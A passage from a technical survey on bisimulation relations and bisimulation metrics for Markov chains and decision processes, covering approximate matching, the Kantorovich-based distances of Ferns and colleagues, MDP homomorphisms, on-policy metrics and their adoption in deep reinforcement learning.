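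Under the last relation in the table, ε-perturbed bisimulation, states are related if they would be exactly bisimilar in some nearby model. The size of a change is the sum of all the increases and decreases in a state's transition probabilities. States s and t, which move to u with probabilities 0.5 and 0.6, can both be set to 0.55 if each changes by a total of 0.1. To include r, at 0.7, all three could be set to 0.6, but s and r would each have to change by a total of 0.2. Spork and colleagues proved that a proposed grouping works if and only if every group has a central distribution of this kind that is close enough to those of all its members. A program can check this condition quickly.

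Finding a grouping is harder. Spork and colleagues proved that deciding whether two chains are ε-perturbed bisimilar is NP-complete. An algorithm can compute ε-bisimilarity in polynomial time, but the number of steps grows with the seventh power of the number of states, reaching the order of 10²¹ for 1,000 states. Two ε-bisimilar chains can also be far from exactly bisimilar. However small ε is, some ε-bisimilar pairs would not become exactly bisimilar under any change of up to 0.25 per state.

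Exact minimisation is normally a harmless first step, but it can also destroy an approximate match. Suppose a chain contains two exactly bisimilar states, and matching it to another chain requires raising a transition probability in one state and lowering it in the other. Merging the states leaves a single probability, which can't be adjusted both ways. Spork and colleagues constructed chains in which this happens, so two chains can be ε-perturbed bisimilar even though the exact quotient of one is not ε-perturbed bisimilar to the other.

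The problem is still hard when the change can be any size. Fatmi and colleagues proved in 2026 that it is NP-complete to decide whether two states can be made bisimilar by reassigning probabilities among a chain's existing transitions. If they can, some reassignment that uses only the probabilities 0 and 1 will do it, but the result may be far from the original model.

### Recovering a small model from a noisy one

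In 2021, Kiefer and Tang used the idea of a nearby exact match to deal with estimated probabilities. They wanted a small model that is the exact quotient of some chain close to the estimated one. They proved that deciding whether such a model exists with just five states is already NP-hard, so they designed two faster algorithms that look for small models but may not find the smallest.

One algorithm repeatedly merges the two states that would need the least adjustment to become bisimilar if everything else stayed fixed. It averages their probabilities at each merge and stops when every remaining pair would need an adjustment larger than the tolerance. The choice of pair matters. In one example, s₃ is within ε of both s₁ and s₂, but merging it with s₂ requires a change of only ε, while merging it with s₁ requires a change of more than 0.25.

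Merging pairs can fail when two matches depend on each other. Suppose s₁ moves to s₁ or s₂ with equal probability, while t₁ moves to t₁ with probability 0.51 and to t₂ with probability 0.49. If s₂ and t₂ depend on s₁ and t₁ in a similar way, neither pair counts as close until the other has merged. The other algorithm avoids this by adapting partition refinement. It starts with all states of the same label in one block and separates them only when their probabilities of entering the current blocks differ in total by more than the tolerance, so both pairs stay together. After each round, the algorithm averages the probabilities in each block and repeats the process.

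The errors from successive rounds add up at most linearly. If the estimates are within ε of the truth and each round uses a tolerance of ε₂, then after i rounds the result is the exact quotient of a chain within ε + iε₂ of the true one.

Kiefer and Tang tested the algorithms on models from PRISM with fewer than 100,000 states. They sampled transitions for models with fewer than 300 states and added artificial noise to larger ones, where sampling would have taken too long. The noise levels ranged from 0.00001 to 0.01. For almost all the models, they recovered the structure of the true quotient, though not its exact probabilities. Merging pairs took more than two hours on the large models, so only approximate partition refinement was practical there.

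This success depended on a tolerance at least as large as the noise, so that matching states were merged, but not much larger, so that different states stayed separate. An analyst who estimates probabilities from data can often judge the noise from the number of samples, but not how far apart the truly different states are.

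## Measuring the distance between states, 2004 to 2011

A planner who merges states within a tolerance has to choose that tolerance before knowing how far apart the states are. In 2004, Ferns and colleagues proposed first measuring the distance between states. Their distance is zero exactly when two states are bisimilar and otherwise varies smoothly with the states' rewards and transition probabilities.

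This distance is a pseudometric, because two different states can be at distance zero. It still obeys the triangle inequality, d(s, r) ≤ d(s, t) + d(t, r), which Ferns (2007), in *State-Similarity Metrics for Continuous Markov Decision Processes*, describes as a quantitative version of transitivity. If s is close to t and t is close to r, then s and r may be further apart than either pair, but the distance between them is at most the sum of the other two.

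### Formulas with values between 0 and 1

The idea came from verification, where Desharnais, Gupta, Jagadeesan and Panangaden defined a distance in 1999 for systems like Larsen and Skou's black boxes, in which pressing a button either succeeds or fails. As Ferns explains, they started from a theorem that two states are bisimilar exactly when they satisfy the same formulas of a certain logic. They let formulas take values between 0 and 1 instead of true or false, and defined the distance between two states as the largest difference between their values on any formula.

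The simplest formula is the constant 1. The minimum of two formulas corresponds to "and". For a button a, the formula ⟨a⟩f is the average value of f after pressing a, with a refusal counted as 0, multiplied by a discount c. Another operation subtracts a constant from a formula, and a last one caps its value.

In the earlier vending example, after a coin, box A accepts both "tea" and "coffee" half the time and neither otherwise, while box B always accepts exactly one of them. With c = 0.9, the formula ⟨coin⟩ min(⟨tea⟩1, ⟨coffee⟩1) has the value 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.405 for box A and 0 for box B, so the boxes are at least 0.405 apart. Every further button press in a formula multiplies its value by 0.9, so differences that take longer to appear count for less.

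This definition involves infinitely many formulas, which makes the distances awkward to compute. In 2001, van Breugel and Worrell obtained slightly modified distances from an equation and gave the first polynomial-time method for computing them in finite systems. Ferns and colleagues adapted that equation to MDPs by adding rewards.

### The cheapest way to move probability

To compare two states, we need to compare the distributions of their successors. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012) use an analogy from the mathematician Cédric Villani in *Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces*, first published in 2005. Distribution P is a pile of sand and Q is a hole with the same volume. Moving one unit of sand from x to y takes d(x, y) units of work. The Kantorovich distance between P and Q is the least total work needed to fill the hole.

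A plan for moving the sand is a coupling of P and Q, since it specifies how much goes from each x to each y. In symbols,

K(d)(P, Q) = min over couplings λ of Σ λ(x, y) d(x, y)

In the four-state example with p = 0.5 and q = 0.6, the best coupling leaves 0.9 of the probability where it is and moves 0.1 from v to u. If u and v are at distance 1, the Kantorovich distance is 0.1.

K(d)(P, Q) can also be defined without couplings. It is the largest difference between the average of f under P and its average under Q, over all functions f whose values at any x and y differ by at most d(x, y). The formulas of Desharnais and colleagues are functions of this kind, which connects the two approaches.

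Total variation is a more familiar distance between distributions. For distributions P and Q, it is half the sum of |P(x) − Q(x)| over all states. It equals the Kantorovich distance when every two different states are at distance 1, which makes it too crude for comparing states. If s leads to one parking space and t to another just like it, the total variation distance between their next-state distributions is 1, the maximum, but the Kantorovich distance is 0 because the two spaces are bisimilar and therefore at distance 0 from each other.

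### The fixed-point equation

Ferns and colleagues define the distance by

d(s, t) = max over a of [ c_R |R(s, a) − R(t, a)| + c_T K(d)(P(· | s, a), P(· | t, a)) ]

The positive weights c_R and c_T determine how much differences in immediate reward and later differences count, respectively. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the weights add up to at most 1, no distance exceeds 1. Ferns and colleagues suggest c_T = γ and c_R = 1 − γ as a natural choice.

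Like the definition of bisimulation, the equation is recursive because d appears on both sides. A program can solve it by starting with a distance of zero between all states and applying the right-hand side repeatedly. The first pass gives the largest difference in immediate reward, weighted by c_R, and each further pass accounts for one more future step.

The passes converge whenever c_T is below 1. Suppose two candidate distances differ by at most δ for every pair of states. The expected distance under any coupling then also differs by at most δ, because the coupling's probabilities sum to 1, so one pass shrinks the gap to at most c_Tδ. A pass leaves a solution unchanged, so two different solutions would stay the same distance apart, which contradicts this shrinking. There can therefore be only one solution. With c_T = 0.9, 66 passes bring every distance to within 0.001 of its final value.

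Two states at distance zero are bisimilar. If d(s, t) = 0, both terms in the equation are zero for every action, so the rewards match, and some coupling puts all its probability on pairs of successors at distance zero. This is the coupling form of the transition condition, so the relation of being at distance zero is a bisimulation, and s and t are bisimilar.

Conversely, bisimilar states are at distance zero. The passes start with all distances at zero, so suppose that bisimilar pairs are still at distance zero after n passes. If s ~ t, their rewards match and some coupling pairs each successor of s with a bisimilar successor of t. The expected distance under that coupling is zero, so d(s, t) is still zero after the next pass. By induction it is zero after every pass, and therefore in the limit.

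A distance that is simply 0 for bisimilar pairs and 1 for all others has the same property, so it is just as brittle as bisimulation. Ferns and colleagues therefore also required distances to vary smoothly with the rewards and probabilities.

### Distances in the running examples

In the four-state example, u earns 0 forever and v earns 1 forever. With c_R = 0.1 and c_T = 0.9, the equation gives d(u, v) = 0.1 + 0.9 d(u, v), so d(u, v) = 1. States s and t have the same reward, and matching their next-state distributions requires moving probability |p − q| between u and v, so their distance is 0.9|p − q|. The table shows all six distances for p = 0.5 and q = 0.501.

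| Pair | Distance | Difference in value |
|---|---|---|
| u, v | 1 | 10 |
| s, t | 0.0009 | 0.009 |
| s, u | 0.45 | 4.5 |
| s, v | 0.55 | 5.5 |
| t, u | 0.4491 | 4.491 |
| t, v | 0.5509 | 5.509 |

As q approaches 0.5, d(s, t) falls steadily to zero. The distances are also small in the example with two chains of 100 states, where changing q by 0.001 split 101 pairs of bisimilar states. The largest distance within any of those pairs is 0.0009, and s₁₀₀ and t₁₀₀ are about 0.000000024 apart.

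### Why close states have close values

In the table, each distance is exactly a tenth of the difference in value. In general, Ferns and colleagues proved that

c_R |V*(s) − V*(t)| ≤ d(s, t)

whenever γ ≤ c_T. The proof follows value iteration. At the start all values are 0, so the bound holds. Suppose it holds for Vₙ, the values with n steps left. For any action a, let λ be the cheapest coupling of the successors of s and t. The difference between the two averages of Vₙ is the average of Vₙ(x) − Vₙ(y) under λ, so

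c_R |Σₓ P(x | s, a) Vₙ(x) − Σ_y P(y | t, a) Vₙ(y)| ≤ Σ λ(x, y) c_R |Vₙ(x) − Vₙ(y)| ≤ Σ λ(x, y) d(x, y)

The last sum is the Kantorovich distance between the successors. Because γ ≤ c_T, discounting it by γ and adding the reward difference gives at most the bracketed expression in the fixed-point equation. The value of each action therefore differs between s and t by at most d(s, t)/c_R, and so do the highest action values in the two states. The bound therefore holds for Vₙ₊₁ and, in the limit, for V*.

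Close states must have close values, but states with equal values can be far apart. In the eight-state example, states 1 and 3 both have value 3.24 and behave identically under the optimal action a. Under b, state 1 stays where it is, while state 3 moves to 7 with probability 0.1 and to 6 with probability 0.9. State 1 is at distance 1 from state 7 and 0.324 from state 6, so

d(1, 3) = 0.9 × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.324) ≈ 0.35

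Because the metric takes the maximum over actions, it is as strict as bisimulation about action b, so a planner would need a large clustering radius to merge these two states.

Ferns and colleagues also bounded the error from merging states. If the planner puts states within ε of a chosen "seed" state into one cluster and averages their rewards and transition probabilities, the value of a cluster differs from the value of any state in it by at most

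2ε / (c_R(1 − γ))

With c_R = 1 − γ, the bound is 2ε/(1 − γ)². At γ = 0.9 this equals 200ε, which is useless once ε reaches 0.05, because no value exceeds 10. At γ = 0.99, the bound is useless once ε reaches 0.005.

A tighter version of the bound uses the average distance from each state to the members of its cluster. For the cluster {s, t} at q = 0.501, this bound is 0.045, ten times the true error of 0.0045. It is too large because it allows for the same error at every future step, but a run leaves {s, t} immediately and never returns.

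### What a small error does to the distances

Ferns and colleagues built the metric to withstand errors in the model. Suppose an analyst changes each reward by at most e_r and each transition distribution by at most e_p in total variation, and that rewards stay between 0 and 1. Then no distance changes by more than

2(c_R e_r + c_T e_p) / (1 − c_T)

To see why, let Δ be the largest change in the distance between any two states. For a given pair and action, the difference in reward changes by at most 2e_r, since each of the two rewards changes by at most e_r. The cost of transport changes by at most Δ because of the new distances between successors. It also changes by at most e_p for each of the two distributions, because moving a fraction e_p of the probability costs no more than e_p when distances are at most 1. Hence

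Δ ≤ 2c_R e_r + c_T(Δ + 2e_p)

and solving for Δ gives the bound. The 2005 paper proves the same kind of result for distances on a different scale.

If every transition distribution may be wrong by up to 0.001 and the rewards are exact, the bound is 0.018 for c_T = 0.9 and 0.198 for c_T = 0.99. For c_T = 0.999 it is 1.998, which is uninformative because distances can't exceed 1. For c_T = 1, Δ cancels from the inequality, which then gives no bound, and undiscounted distances can jump after an arbitrarily small change.

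Because of this stability, collecting more data makes it easier, rather than harder, to recognize identical states in an estimated model. Suppose s and t are truly identical, with p = q = 0.5. More data makes the two estimates less likely to match exactly, but it also shrinks the typical estimated distance between s and t, from about 0.02 with 1,000 recorded transitions per state to about 0.0006 with a million.

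The metric adds up small differences over many steps, but a low c_T gives later differences little weight. In the earlier example, one machine is reliable and the other fails with probability 0.001 at each step. With c_R = 1 − c_T, their working states are 0.009 apart when c_T = 0.9 and 0.5 apart when c_T = 0.999. The larger distance is an advantage over a fixed tolerance of 0.001, which would merge the machines whatever the discount factor. But a planner using c_T = 0.9 will consider a machine that is certain to fail eventually almost the same as one that never fails.

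### An experiment on a 5 by 5 grid

Ferns and colleagues tried the metric on a grid of 25 cells with five actions: north, south, east, west and stay. Moving south earns 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4, depending on the row. Moving east earns 0.5, 0.53, 0.56 or 0.59, depending on the column. Staying in the southeast corner earns 1, and everything else earns 0. No two cells have the same pair of rewards for moving south and east, so exact bisimulation can't merge any of them.

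They set c_T = γ and c_R = 1 − γ, and computed the distance between every pair of cells for discount factors of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Starting from one seed cell, they added a new cluster whenever a cell was more than ε from every existing seed. They then solved the averaged model and compared its values with the true ones for a range of ε.

They also tested a metric that replaces the Kantorovich distance with total variation over the bisimulation classes. It needs only one pass once the classes are known, and it ran 100 to 10,000 times faster. The two metrics gave clusterings of similar size when γ was low. At high γ, the total-variation metric merged no cells until ε reached a certain level, then abruptly merged them all into one cluster.

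The collapse occurs because total variation treats successors in different classes as completely different, however similar they are. Two cells with no successor class in common are therefore at least γ apart, so at γ = 0.9 their distances all fall between 0.9 and 1. At γ = 0.1, rewards account for most of the distance, so the choice of metric matters less.

This shortcut also brings back the original fragility. In the two-chain example, changing q from 0.5 to 0.501 raises the total-variation distance between s₁ and t₁ from 0 to 0.9, because their successors no longer share a class. The Kantorovich version rises from 0 to only 0.00081.

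The sharper error bound was much tighter than 2ε/(c_R(1 − γ)) on this grid, and its curve had nearly the same shape as the true error curve. Both bounds loosened as γ rose. The experiment shows how the metrics behave, but it does not show that they save work, because Ferns and colleagues first computed all the distances, which they described as impractical.

### What the distances cost

Each pass solves a transport problem for every pair of states and every action. Ferns and colleagues estimated the total work as |A||S|⁴ log|S| times the number of passes. Kemertas and Jepson (2022), in *Approximate Policy Iteration with Bisimulation Metrics*, give |S|⁵ instead of |S|⁴ because they use a higher worst-case running time for each transport problem. For 1,000 states, 10 actions and 66 passes, even the lower estimate is several thousand trillion steps, compared with about ten billion for exact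 minimisation.

Ferns reports running times from experiments with colleagues in 2006. One method solved every transport problem exactly. Another saved each solution as a starting point for the next pass. The third drew ten sample transitions for each state and action, found the cheapest way to pair up the samples, and averaged the distances over 30 runs. These are the times for a discount factor of 0.9:

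| Problem | States | Exact | Exact, reusing solutions | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 by 3 grid | 36 | 41 s | 15 s | 86 s |
| Coffee-delivery robot | 64 | 1,024 s | Out of memory | 1,037 s |
| 5 by 5 grid | 100 | Out of memory | Out of memory | 654 s |
| 7 by 7 grid | 196 | Out of memory | Out of memory | 2,625 s |

A grid has four states per cell because the agent's orientation matters. Sampling was no faster than the exact method where both finished, but it used far less memory: 80 kilobytes instead of 80 megabytes on the smallest grid. Sampling still took 44 minutes to compare 196 states. Solving that MDP directly by value iteration takes about 10 million multiplications, which a computer can do in well under a second.

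Computing all the distances is at least as hard as solving the MDP, so some of the heavy computation is unavoidable. Suppose we add an absorbing state with reward 0 to an MDP whose rewards are never negative. Ferns and Precup point out in *Bisimulation Metrics are Optimal Value Functions* that the distance from this state to any other gives the other state's optimal value. In the four-state example, u is such an absorbing state, and d(s, u) = 0.45 is a tenth of the value of s.

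They also proved that the distances are the optimal values of a larger MDP, whose states are pairs of original states and whose reward is the weighted difference between the two original rewards. The agent picks actions to make the total difference as large as possible, while the successors are coupled to make it as small as possible. Methods for solving MDPs can therefore also compute the distances, but on a problem with |S|² states.

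A planner who needs only an upper bound on the distance between states can use a transport distance that takes less computation. Kemertas and Jepson recommend Sinkhorn distances, which limit how far a coupling may depart from matching successors independently. Computing one takes about |S|² log|S| steps instead of |S|³ log|S|, and graphics processors can compute many at once. The bounds on value still hold, but these distances are larger, so the same radius may produce more clusters.

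Computing distances can still be worthwhile if many later tasks reuse them, or if a good approximation takes little computation. It makes little sense as a way to solve one small MDP once.

### Continuous states

The metric is more useful when states are continuous, because direct value iteration can't list them all and exact bisimulation classes may each contain only one state. The 2005 paper extended the definition to such problems, assuming that rewards and transition distributions vary continuously with the state. The transport problems become infinite, and the proofs need measure theory. Rewards that jump, as at the edge of a goal region, violate the assumption, and the paper suggests smoothing them slightly. Ferns and Precup cite a later theorem showing that smoothing is unnecessary if one chooses a suitable notion of continuity for each MDP.

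In the paper's worked example, states are positions x between 0 and 1. Action a gives a reward of 1 − x and moves the agent to a random position, while action b gives a reward of x and leaves the agent where it is. Any two positions have different rewards, so no two are bisimilar. With c_R = 1 − c_T, the distance between x and y is |x − y|, so dividing the line into 100 equal intervals gives clusters no more than 0.01 across. At γ = 0.9, the averaged model's values are within 0.05 of the true values, which go up to 10.

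The metric also places mirror-image positions very close together in the example of the ball on a track, whose position halves at each step. Exact bisimulation lost this symmetry because a measurement error of 0.001x in the reward left no two positions bisimilar. With weights of 0.1 and 0.9, the distance between positions x and −x is 0.0002|x| + 0.9 d(x/2, −x/2), which works out at about 0.00036|x|.

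Computing such distances was harder than defining them. In 2005, Ferns and colleagues called their methods for computing them "not satisfactory". Ferns's 2007 thesis presented a method, described there as the first, for estimating these metrics in continuous systems. The method samples transitions from a finite set of states and uses the estimates there to approximate the distances everywhere else. It requires a compact state space, such as a closed interval. The full journal version of the theory appeared in 2011. Later researchers trained neural networks to approximate the distances, and *Expressivity of bisimulation pseudometrics over analytic state spaces* (2025) continues the theoretical work.

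### Where one cluster ends

A planner who wants a smaller MDP still has to turn distances into groups, which makes the boundaries arbitrary again. In the earlier chain of 101 states, state i moves to a goal with probability i/100. If the goal is v, the other possible next state is u, and all 101 states have reward 0, neighbouring states are 0.009 apart. With a radius of 0.05, a group can include up to five states on each side of its seed.

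If the planner goes through the states in numerical order, the seeds are 0, 6, 12 and so on, which makes 17 clusters. States 5 and 6 are in different clusters although they are only 0.009 apart, while states 0 and 5 are 0.045 apart and share one. If the planner takes states 5, 16, 27 and so on first, ten clusters are enough. A small change in one probability can also move a state outside the radius of its seed, which changes the clusters as suddenly as it would change exact classes.

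The distances don't depend on the order or the radius, so a planner can avoid this problem by not clustering states. Ferns and colleagues suggest using the metric in nearest-neighbour methods, which estimate the value of a state from similar states with known values. If s has a known value of 4.5 and d(s, t) = 0.0009, the value bound puts the value of t between 4.491 and 4.509.

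## Matching different actions, or only one policy, 2003 to 2021

Measuring a distance between states allows for small errors in a model, but bisimulation is also strict in two other ways. It matches actions by name, so two rooms that are mirror images of each other don't match. It also compares every action, so two otherwise identical states don't match if a single action has different outcomes in them, even one that no sensible policy would take. Researchers have relaxed both requirements. Allowing actions to be renamed sacrifices little safety, but ignoring the actions that a policy avoids can hide a serious danger.

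### Mirror-image rooms

Suppose a robot is in one of two rooms, each a row of three cells. Room L has its door at the left end, and room R has its door at the right end. Each cell's number is its distance from the door, so L1 is next to the door of room L and R3 is at the far end of room R. The robot can move left or right. Going through a door earns a reward of 1 and takes the robot outside, where it stays forever with reward 0. Every other move earns 0, and moving into a wall leaves the robot where it is.

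With a discount factor of 0.9, cells 1, 2 and 3 have values 1, 0.9 and 0.81 in both rooms, but no two of the seven states are bisimilar. L1 and R1 fail the reward condition because "left" earns 1 in L1 and 0 in R1. L2 and R2 are not bisimilar because "left" leads from L2 to L1 but from R2 to R3, and the same reasoning applies to L3 and R3.

A planner that merged the mirror-image cells anyway would have to pick one action for both cells in each pair. Any fixed choice that gets the robot from L3 to the door would trap it in R3.

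### Renaming the actions

Ravindran and Barto (2003), in *SMDP Homomorphisms*, let the match rename actions differently in each state. An MDP homomorphism maps an MDP to another, usually smaller one. A function f sends each state s to a state f(s) of the smaller MDP, and for each s a function g_s sends the actions available in s to actions of the smaller MDP. Writing R′ and P′ for the smaller MDP's rewards and probabilities, two conditions must hold for every state s and action a:

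- Rewards: R′(f(s), g_s(a)) = R(s, a).
- Transitions: for every state y of the smaller MDP, P′(y | f(s), g_s(a)) equals the total probability that a leads from s to a state that f sends to y.

In the example, "left" in room L and "right" in room R both become "towards the door", and the other two moves become "away from the door". The seven states reduce to four, one for each distance from the door and one for outside.

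*An Algebraic Approach to Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Ravindran, 2004) shows that if every action keeps its name, this kind of matching is equivalent to bisimulation. With renaming, Q*(s, a) = Q*(f(s), g_s(a)), by the same induction on the number of steps left as for bisimulation. The planner then has to translate the smaller model's policy back to the original model, which Ravindran calls lifting. In each state, the robot takes an action whose new name is the one the policy picked. If several actions share that name, any way of choosing among them works.

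To find the renaming, Ravindran applies partition refinement to state-action pairs. The example has 14 pairs. (L1, left) and (R1, right) start in one block because they earn 1, and the other 12 start in another. L1 and R1 now match, since each has one action in each block and no other state does. Next, (L2, left) and (R2, right) leave the large block because they lead to L1 or R1, so L2 and R2 match as well. The splitting stops at four groups of states.

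This method runs in time polynomial in the number of pairs, yet Ravindran and Barto say that finding the smallest model is NP-hard. The two statements are consistent if the NP-hardness claim refers to factored models, for which Dean and Givan proved a similar result.

Problems are seldom symmetric as a whole. In one of Ravindran and Barto's tests, a robot has to collect an object from each of five similar rooms and then reach a central corridor. The full problem has no useful homomorphism, so Ravindran and Barto matched only the states inside the rooms. A program that learned one policy for fetching the object and leaving, and translated it for each room, improved faster than a program that learned five separate policies.

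### A distance that pairs up actions

Renaming doesn't cure the sensitivity to small changes. If the robot slips with probability 0.1 in room L and 0.101 in room R, the rooms no longer match. Taylor, Precup and Panangaden (2008), in *Bounding Performance Loss in Approximate MDP Homomorphisms*, therefore defined a distance that allows renaming. It first compares action a in state s with action b in state t:

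δ(s, a; t, b) = c_R |R(s, a) − R(t, b)| + c_T K(d)(P(· | s, a), P(· | t, b))

Each action in either state then gets the closest partner in the other state, and the distance between the states is the worst of these best matches:

d_lax(s, t) = max[ max_a min_b δ(s, a; t, b), max_b min_a δ(s, a; t, b) ]

Two states at distance zero are lax bisimilar, which means that every action in either state has a matching action in the other, with the same reward and the same probability of entering each class. Taylor and colleagues proved that two states are lax bisimilar exactly when some homomorphism maps them to the same state.

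For each action in one state, a single action in the other must match both its reward and its transitions. The appendix of *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes* lists these requirements separately. Read literally, that would allow one action to match the reward and another to match the transitions. Suppose that in s, "left" earns 1 and leads to a state worth 10, while "right" earns 0 and leads to a worthless state. In t, "left" earns 1 and leads to the worthless state, while "right" earns 0 and leads to the state worth 10. The two states meet the separate requirements, but with a discount factor of 0.9, s is worth 10 and t is worth only 9.

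When γ ≤ c_T, the new distance gives a tighter bound on values than the ordinary bisimulation metric d:

c_R |V*(s) − V*(t)| ≤ d_lax(s, t) ≤ d(s, t)

The second inequality holds because each action can still be matched with the same action in the other state, so allowing other matches cannot increase the distance. With c_R = 0.1 and c_T = 0.9, the ordinary metric puts L1 and R1 0.181 apart, although their values are equal. It puts L1 closer to the outside state, at a distance of 0.1, although that state has value 0. The lax distance between L1 and R1 is 0.

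Taylor and colleagues tested the lax distance and the ordinary metric on a cross-shaped grid of 25 cells, with a reward of 1 at the centre and an agent that moves in the intended direction with probability 0.8. As the clustering radius grew, the lax distance soon reduced the grid to six or seven clusters. The natural grouping has seven: the centre and six sets of four cells, with the cells in each set equally far from the centre. The ordinary metric tended to merge neighbouring cells first, although neighbours can behave quite differently.

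To make the comparison fair to the ordinary metric, Taylor and colleagues halved the cluster radius for the lax distance, because its error bound is twice as large for a given radius. The lax distance takes more computation because it compares every action in one state with every action in the other. With four actions, each pair of states needs 16 transport problems per pass instead of four.

Panangaden and colleagues later extended homomorphisms and lifted policies to continuous states and actions, where a symmetry may be a rotation through any angle.

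### Risk under a translated policy

Renaming actions preserves risk as long as the policy is translated too. The earlier argument about whole runs then still applies, so the distribution of returns stays the same. If matching states must have the same labels, the probability of any hazard also stays the same.

The guarantee does not hold without translation. A controller that always goes left earns a return of 0.81 from L3 and 0 from R3, so a successful test in room L is no evidence that the same controller works in room R.

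Two actions with the same modelled rewards and transitions can also differ in ways that the model omits. For example, "left" and "right" are not interchangeable if turning left strains a worn wheel. Taylor and colleagues let the modeller restrict which actions can be matched, so a modeller who knows about the wheel could prevent this match.

Relaxing the requirements further can hide the risks entirely. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Homomorphic Mappings for Value-Preserving State Aggregation in Markov Decision Processes*, consider exact preservation of rewards and transitions too restrictive for many applications. Their weaker condition requires the value of each group to be a fixed weighted average of the original states' values, and they prove that optimal policies carry over. But in an MDP containing only u and v from the four-state example, this condition lets a planner replace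 both states with one that earns 0.5 forever, which neither u nor v does.

### An action that no sensible policy takes

Renaming actions can't help if an action has no counterpart. Suppose a robot can work in a hall or on a balcony without a railing. "Work" earns 1 and leaves the robot where it is. "Step aside" earns 0. If the robot steps aside in the hall, it bumps into a wall and stays put, but on the balcony it falls and is wrecked, with reward 0 forever.

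With a discount factor of 0.9, the hall and the balcony both have an optimal value of 10, because the best policy is always to work. Bisimulation separates them because the robot can fall from the balcony. With the same weights as before, the hall is at the maximum distance of 1 from the wreck, so the hall and the balcony are 0.9 apart. The lax distance is also 0.9, since nothing the robot does in the hall leads to a state like the wreck.

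Pablo Samuel Castro's *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes* calls bisimulation metrics pessimistic because they depend on the worst action, even if that action never leads to a good outcome. Castro considers this pessimism desirable for guaranteeing safe behaviour but too restrictive for many practical problems. Castro and Precup had earlier found that it gave poor results when they used bisimulation metrics to transfer policies.

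### Comparing states under one policy

Castro's alternative, on-policy bisimulation, compares states only under a given policy π. It first averages the rewards and transition probabilities over the actions that π might choose:

R_π(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) R(s, a)

P_π(C | s) = Σₐ π(a | s) P(C | s, a)

An equivalence relation is a π-bisimulation if related states have the same R_π and the same P_π for every equivalence class C. The corresponding metric replaces the maximum over actions with these averages:

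d_π(s, t) = c_R |R_π(s) − R_π(t)| + c_T K(d_π)(P_π(· | s), P_π(· | t))

Castro sets c_R = 1 and c_T = γ, and proves that the values of s and t under π then differ by at most d_π(s, t). Neural methods still use the on-policy metric, as in *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026).

The table compares the distances with weights of 0.1 and 0.9. In the last row, the robot makes the wrong move 1% of the time.

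| Distance | L1 and R1 | Hall and balcony |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bisimulation metric | 0.181 | 0.9 |
| Lax | 0 | 0.9 |
| On-policy, best policy | 0 | 0 |
| On-policy, 1% wrong moves | 0 | 0.082 |

On-policy bisimulation matches the mirror-image rooms without renaming actions, because averaging over the policy's actions removes their names. But it isn't always more lenient than ordinary bisimulation. *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) points out that two bisimilar states can fail to match if the policy acts differently in them. In the eight-state example, the policy that got stuck in state 5 acted differently in states 4 and 5. The exact on-policy relation is also as sensitive to small changes in the model as ordinary bisimulation is, which is why a metric is used instead.

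The averaging can hide risk even if the policy never changes. If π chooses at random between actions, R_π keeps only their mean reward, so π-bisimilar states can have different distributions of returns, as they can under a definition based on expected rewards. The distributions are the same if π is deterministic and the state and action determine the reward, because nothing is averaged.

### When the policy changes

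The hall and the balcony are at distance 0 under the best policy, and the robot is equally safe in both as long as it follows that policy exactly. If it steps aside by mistake 1% of the time, its chance of falling within 100 steps is 63% on the balcony and still zero in the hall. The on-policy distance rises only to 0.082 because of discounting, as with the reliable and faulty machines.

Kemertas and Jepson compare the metrics of two policies using the total variation distance between the policies. If that distance is at most η in every state, the average rewards change by at most η, and so do the transition distributions in total variation. The earlier bound for model errors then applies. When c_R + c_T = 1, no on-policy distance changes by more than 2η/(1 − c_T). With c_T = 0.9, this limit is 0.2 for η = 0.01 and reaches 1, the largest possible distance, at η = 0.05. The bound therefore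 doesn't limit how much the distances can change when retraining changes the policy substantially.

In *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Cameron Allen and colleagues argue that full bisimulation "can be too strong" because it accounts for policies the agent may never use. They consider the on-policy version potentially too weak because the metric and representation must be updated whenever the policy changes, which happens constantly while an agent explores or learns.

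In the two-room example, π-bisimulation can merge states that need different actions. Suppose an untrained robot always moves away from the door. It never earns a reward, so all seven states are π-bisimilar and collapse into one class. No policy defined on that class can choose "left" in room L and "right" in room R, so the robot can't learn the best policy until it splits the class. Ordinary bisimulation would separate all seven states, and lax bisimulation would separate the three distances.

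*MICo* (2021) attributes the ordinary metric's good guarantees for merging states to its strictness, but notes that the metric may be a poor guide to how similar two states are under a particular policy. The on-policy metric is therefore often more useful for predicting the returns of a fixed, reliable controller. In a safety analysis, however, the action that the controller avoids may matter most, because a fault, an exploratory move or later training could lead the controller to take it.

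A designer who wants to treat the hall and the balcony alike can add a railing to the balcony instead of changing the definition of bisimulation. Stepping aside would then have the same result in both places, so ordinary bisimulation would merge them. On-policy bisimulation under the best policy merges them with or without the railing.

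## Bisimulation in deep reinforcement learning, 2019 to 2026

On-policy bisimulation became popular because a neural network can learn it from recorded experience. In deep reinforcement learning, networks learn by trial and error to choose actions, often from camera images. The networks cannot list their states or look up transition probabilities, so researchers turned the equations of bisimulation into losses, the quantities that training minimizes.

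### Why images revived the idea

A colour image of 84 by 84 pixels consists of 21,168 numbers, so a robot's camera will almost never record the same image twice, but most of those numbers may be irrelevant to the task. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (Freed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car, which has to track the road, traffic signals and other vehicles but not the leaves on nearby trees. A program trained to reconstruct its images uses much of its capacity to represent the leaves.

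*Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) models such problems by treating each image as generated from a task state and background noise. The noise changes on its own and affects neither the rewards nor the task state. Two images of the same task state are therefore exactly bisimilar, and they remain so after a small change in the task's transition probabilities, because the change is the same for every background.

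So exact matches are common here but hard to find, because a program can't estimate transition probabilities for each image if no image ever recurs. Instead, it trains an encoder, a network that turns each image into a short list of numbers called its code. Ideally, two images would get the same code exactly when they are bisimilar.

### DeepMDP: predicting the reward and the next code

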